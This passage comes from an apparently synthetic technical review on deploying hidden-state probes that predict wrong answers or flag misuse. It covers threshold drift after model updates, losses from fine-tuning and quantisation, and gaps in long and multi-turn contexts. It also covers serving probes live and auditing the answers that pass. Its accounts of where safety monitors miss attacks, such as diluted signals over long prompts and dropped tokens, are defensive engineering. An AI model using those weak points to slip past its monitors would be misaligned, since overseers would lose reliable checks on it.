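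**Fresh labels from outside evidence** have the strongest support. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with majority votes as labels, and obtained correct answers for 20% of the questions. In their method, CARE, a small classifier uses hidden states, answer lengths and agreement to estimate whether each majority vote is right. CARE keeps the most reliable votes, obtains correct answers where a wrong vote would distort training most, and discards the other questions. It refits the classifier on the new labels during training. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

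| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, with correct answers for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, with correct answers for a chosen 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Correct answers for every question | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Placing the labels at random hardly helped, and training still collapsed. The random method also improved when it trained only on its labelled questions, so part of CARE's advantage comes from discarding doubtful votes. A study by He and colleagues gives some further support for using outside evidence. A reward based on checking solutions, which can be much easier than finding them, kept improving their model without the usual collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary.

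**Limits on optimisation** include stopping early, drawing fewer answers and penalising changes from the original model. They can prevent the later decline, but He and colleagues' tests suggest that tuning such settings mostly delays it. Prasad and colleagues penalised departures from a reference model but replaced that reference with the current model every 192 steps, so the penalty didn't limit the total change. There is no general rule for how far training can safely go. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier researchers often took the learned score as given and didn't examine how much optimisation the data used to learn it can support.

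The score may keep rising after accuracy has started to fall, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop training. The team needs correctness labels from a source other than the predictor for a sample of answers from each saved version of the model, including answers that pass the score threshold. It should stop training when the error rate in these samples stops falling. It can also use the labels to reset the threshold, and can collect more through random audits once the model is deployed.

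## Running the predictor in service and deciding when to refit it

A predictor can stop working even if users keep asking the same questions. Its weights and threshold were fitted to one version of the language model under one set of conditions. If the operator later installs a new version, trains the model further, compresses it, rewrites its system prompt or allows longer conversations, the hidden states may change, and the predictor will keep producing scores without an error message.

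### A threshold that no longer fits

The simplest fault is a shift in all the scores. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 answers are wrong, the AUROC is 0.90, and the threshold flags 5% of the right answers. The table shows what happens in that example when an update moves every score by half a standard deviation.

| | Scores move down | No change | Scores move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
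| Wrong answers flagged | 74 | 113 | 149 |
| False alarms | 157 | 490 | 1,236 |
| All flags | 231 | 603 | 1,385 |

The AUROC reveals neither shift.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes that detect harmful prompts, not wrong answers, across 16 updates of public models. They trained each probe on the older version of a model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the newer version. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In that one test with the large fall, an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from v0.1 to v0.2, recall dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every test.

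Moving from a base model to its chat version harmed the predictor more than most later updates did, but the two groups of tests also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not be the cause. Running identical weights on another type of graphics processor changed the false-alarm rate by less than 1%.

Shire and Kim also tested a check that needs no new labels. It compares the scores of stored harmless prompts before and after the update:

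estimated change in false-alarm rate = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the old scores, μ₁ and σ₁ are those of the new scores, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. If T was 2.33 standard deviations above the old mean and the mean rises by half a standard deviation, the ratio is about 3.4, so a 1% false-alarm rate would become 3.4%. In the first group of tests, which covered many layers of each model, the check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC caught 2%. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target.

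An operator of a reliability predictor can't copy this method exactly. A harmless prompt stays harmless when the model changes, but marks given to the old model's answers don't apply to the new model's answers. The nearest equivalent is to keep a fixed set of questions with reference answers, so that a program can mark the new answers after every update.

### Fine-tuning and quantisation

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples. Quantisation stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, compared their effects on probes for four safety-related properties, such as whether a prompt contains personal data. Depending on the method, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC after fine-tuning, compared with 0.8% to 3.3% after quantisation.

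The damage also depended on what the probe detects. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal data lost that much, compared with 8% of those that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. In a small additional test, probes on the model's responses lost more AUROC than probes on prompts (0.082 against 0.030), so predictors that use the hidden states of answers may also degrade more. Retraining a probe on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the loss, which suggests that fine-tuning usually moves the signal without destroying it.

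*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found much smaller losses. The study trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models, then applied them to each model's chat version and to a version trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the change in AUROC ranged only from −0.015 to +0.053. A linear probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector, so a model can change a lot without affecting the scores much. But AUROC doesn't show the whole effect. Shire and Kim note that the transferred probes flagged more harmless but alarming prompts on the versions trained on reasoning.

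*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) used the same prompts as Tsatsos, but found that ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 of AUROC after a short fine-tuning on refusals. The prompts therefore don't explain the disagreement, though the models and the kind of training also differed. I would not try to predict from these studies which probes will still work after a given update, since testing a probe takes far less work than explaining a failure afterwards.

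The position of the token may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes trained on base models worked nearly as well on the final versions when they used the tokens of a supplied text. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained and tested on the same version often worked less well on the final models than on the base models, a loss that refitting can't fully repair.

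The accidental mismatch in *Grounding Probes* showed that changing numerical precision isn't always harmless. A team that plans to serve a compressed model should fit the probe on that model, as *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* did with three 4-bit models.

### Updates and probes that predict correctness

Most of this evidence comes from safety probes, whose labels depend only on the prompt. Bakker and Louizos also tested probes that use the hidden states of a mathematics solution's first 128 tokens to predict whether the solution will be right. To make probes portable between models, they describe each solution relative to 300 fixed examples, called anchors. They join the hidden states from all layers into one long vector and measure its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor. The probe takes these 300 angles as input, so its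 input has the same form for every model.

Among four models, probes transferred this way from one model to another had an average AUROC of 0.780, about the same as ordinary probes trained on each model (0.779). On a fifth model, GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe scored only 0.524, even though the signal was present: a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.787. A team that switched to GPT-OSS and kept its old probe would have flagged solutions almost at random.

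Smaller changes look less dangerous. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained success predictors on saved versions of a model still in training, and report that the predictors remained useful on later versions. Their best design, a small network that combines hidden states from many layers, had an average AUROC of 0.789 on the version that supplied its training data, compared with 0.581 for a linear probe.

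There is less evidence about system prompts, the operator's standing instructions that precede the user's text. In three of the updates in Shire and Kim's study, the default system text or chat format changed along with the weights. The false-alarm rate more than doubled in two of them and barely moved in the third, but the study doesn't show how much of the effect came from the new weights and how much from the new text or format. An operator can easily test the effect of a system prompt by changing only the prompt and running the question set again.

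### Long contexts and many-turn conversations

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes what Google DeepMind learned from building probes for its Gemini models. These probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not factual errors, so the paper is useful for its engineering, but its error rates don't measure how well a reliability predictor would work.

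The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and short conversations, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the share of attacks each method missed and the share of long harmless prompts it flagged. The last row shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified each prompt by following written instructions.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
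|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Averaging dilutes the signal far more here than it does with token probabilities. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes about one nine-thousandth of the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the rest of a very long prompt can still outweigh the request. The rolling-window design computes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest, so the length of the surrounding text matters much less. It recovered nearly all the performance lost on long prompts without any long training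 examples. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

Taking a maximum has a drawback too, because false alarms add up over a long text as they do over the steps of an agent's run. One design that took a maximum missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

The new designs helped less with conversations that become harmful over several turns. The rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of these attacks, even though its training data included such conversations. A reliability predictor could have similar trouble when one false statement appears in a long answer, or when an error depends on something the user said ten turns earlier. The operator should report recall separately for each range of lengths and turn counts.

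Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a larger model. Their system passes prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and lets Gemini 2.5 Flash decide the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The same arrangement could work for wrong answers if the larger model can recognise the errors it receives.

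### Probes in a live server

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library of the same name for running probes while a model generates text. Servers usually process many requests in a batch, and the batch changes at every step, so the software has to match each hidden state to the right request and token. Some serving software also splits the hidden state into two parts and adds them only in the next layer. Reading only the first part would give the probe the wrong numbers without producing an error. Whenever the serving software changes, teams should therefore check that the server's hidden states match those used to train the probe.

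The library can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe pauses generation while it runs and can stop the answer. An asynchronous probe works from a queue while generation continues, so its result may come too late to stop the answer.

For an inline probe, the operator can set a time limit, such as 250 milliseconds, and choose whether generation continues ("fail open") or stops ("fail closed") when the probe fails or exceeds the limit. Khatri suggests failing open for quality monitors and failing closed for safety gates. After five failures in a row, a circuit breaker switches the probe to a simpler mode and logs a warning. In that mode the server waits as long as the probe takes, so an operator should test what happens when a probe never responds. With vLLM, a widely used serving engine, one slow inline probe also delays every other request in the batch.

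An overloaded asynchronous probe can lose data or slow generation. Khatri tested one that took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model needed to generate it. When the queue could drop its oldest entries, generation kept its speed but the probe processed only 479 of 1,008 hidden states. When the queue couldn't drop anything, generation slowed by about half.

Dropped data is a serious problem for a predictor that looks for one false name or date in a long answer, because the relevant token may be among those lost. The system should record an answer with missing data as unscored or partly scored. If it treats missing scores as low risk, a server fault will look like an improvement in the model.

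Running the predictor can take little computation. When Khatri tested GPT-2 on a laptop processor, eight small neural-network probes took 1.28 milliseconds per generated token, or 2.7% of the generation time. The share would be larger on a graphics processor, which generates tokens much faster.

### Disclosed use by companies

Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed misuse probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their published error rates come from test sets, some of which Google built from user traffic with personal data removed.

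Published work on factual errors is at an earlier stage. Prasad and colleagues used their probes in Goodfire's research on training, and Obeso and colleagues judged their method too unreliable for production. Neither paper establishes whether any company uses internal signals to flag factual errors in a deployed model. A company could do this without publishing it, so the lack of a paper is weak evidence either way.

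### Auditing the answers that pass

Reviewing flagged answers gives the precision but not the recall, since the missed errors are all among the answers that passed. Suppose reviewers check all 603 flagged answers in the example and find 113 wrong. They also check 500 of the 9,397 passed answers, chosen at random, and find 5 wrong. That is 1%, which suggests about 94 missed errors in total, so

estimated recall = 113 / (113 + 94) = 55%

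The estimate is close to the true value of 57%, but the reviewers can't know that. With 5 errors in 500 answers, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.33% to 2.32%, or about 31 to 218 missed errors, which corresponds to recall between 79% and 34%. The next table shows how the range narrows with larger audits if the observed error rate stays at 1%.

| Passed answers reviewed | Errors found | 95% range for recall |
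|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 18% to 98% |
| 500 | 5 | 34% to 79% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 44% to 66% |

As with AUROC, the width of the range depends mainly on the number of errors found. An audit of 100 answers that finds no errors is still compatible with a recall as low as about 29%. Reviewing 2,000 answers takes 67 hours at two minutes each. A team can spread this work over several weeks and pool the results, as long as the model and its set-up don't change meanwhile.

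Sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed errors are more common, helps only a little. In this example, the best split of the 500 reviews between the riskiest sixth of the passed answers and the rest would reduce the standard error from about 40 missed errors to 35. The gain is small because the low-risk group is so large that even a very low error rate there adds many missed errors.

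Audits are also slow to reveal a change. If the scores fell as in the first table, an audit of 500 would find six or seven errors on average instead of four or five, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. But the number of flags would fall from 603 to 231 on the first day. An operator needs both measures, because the flag count can miss other faults. If the predictor lost all ability to rank answers while the scores of right answers stayed the same, it would still flag about 500.

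### A routine for updates

1. Record everything the predictor depends on, including the model version, numerical precision, system prompt, chat format, serving software, layer and threshold. Treat a change in any of them as a reason to test again. Providers sometimes update a hosted model on their own schedule, so fix the version where possible.

2. Before an update, run the new set-up on the fixed question set and mark the answers. Compare AUROC, recall and the false-alarm rate at the old threshold with their previous values. Include long answers and long conversations if users produce them.

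3. Run the predictor in shadow on live traffic, which means storing its scores without showing flags or withholding answers. Continue until a random audit has found enough errors to estimate recall. LoRA probes need a separate copy of the model for this, because they can change what users see. In one of Obeso and colleagues' examples, the model with a LoRA probe still named the wrong referee but added that it could not confirm the name.

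4. After launch, track the flag rate, the share of unscored answers and the average score every day. With about 603 flags expected per 10,000 answers, chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 70. Real traffic varies more than that, so base the limits on the shadow period. Keep auditing a random sample of passed answers every week, even when nothing seems wrong.

5. Match the repair to the fault. If AUROC has held but the flag rate has moved, set the threshold again on newly marked answers. If the ranking is sound but the probabilities are wrong, recalibrate. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) found this pattern when predictors trained on English questions scored questions in other languages. If AUROC has fallen, refit the probe on the new model's own answers and then recalibrate it, as *HARISSA* does after fine-tuning.

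6. Decide in advance what the system will do without a working predictor. It could keep the old model version in service, send high-stakes answers to a person, or show a general warning on every answer. Token probabilities can serve as a temporary score, but they also need a threshold fitted to the new model.

A repair that needs no labels can serve as a stopgap in step 5. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fitted a map from the updated model's hidden states to the old model's, and then applied the old probe. In all 111 damaged cases, this recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that similar maps preserved AUROC but often left the false-alarm rate far from its target. The team would still have to set the threshold again, which for a reliability predictor requires marked answers from the new model.
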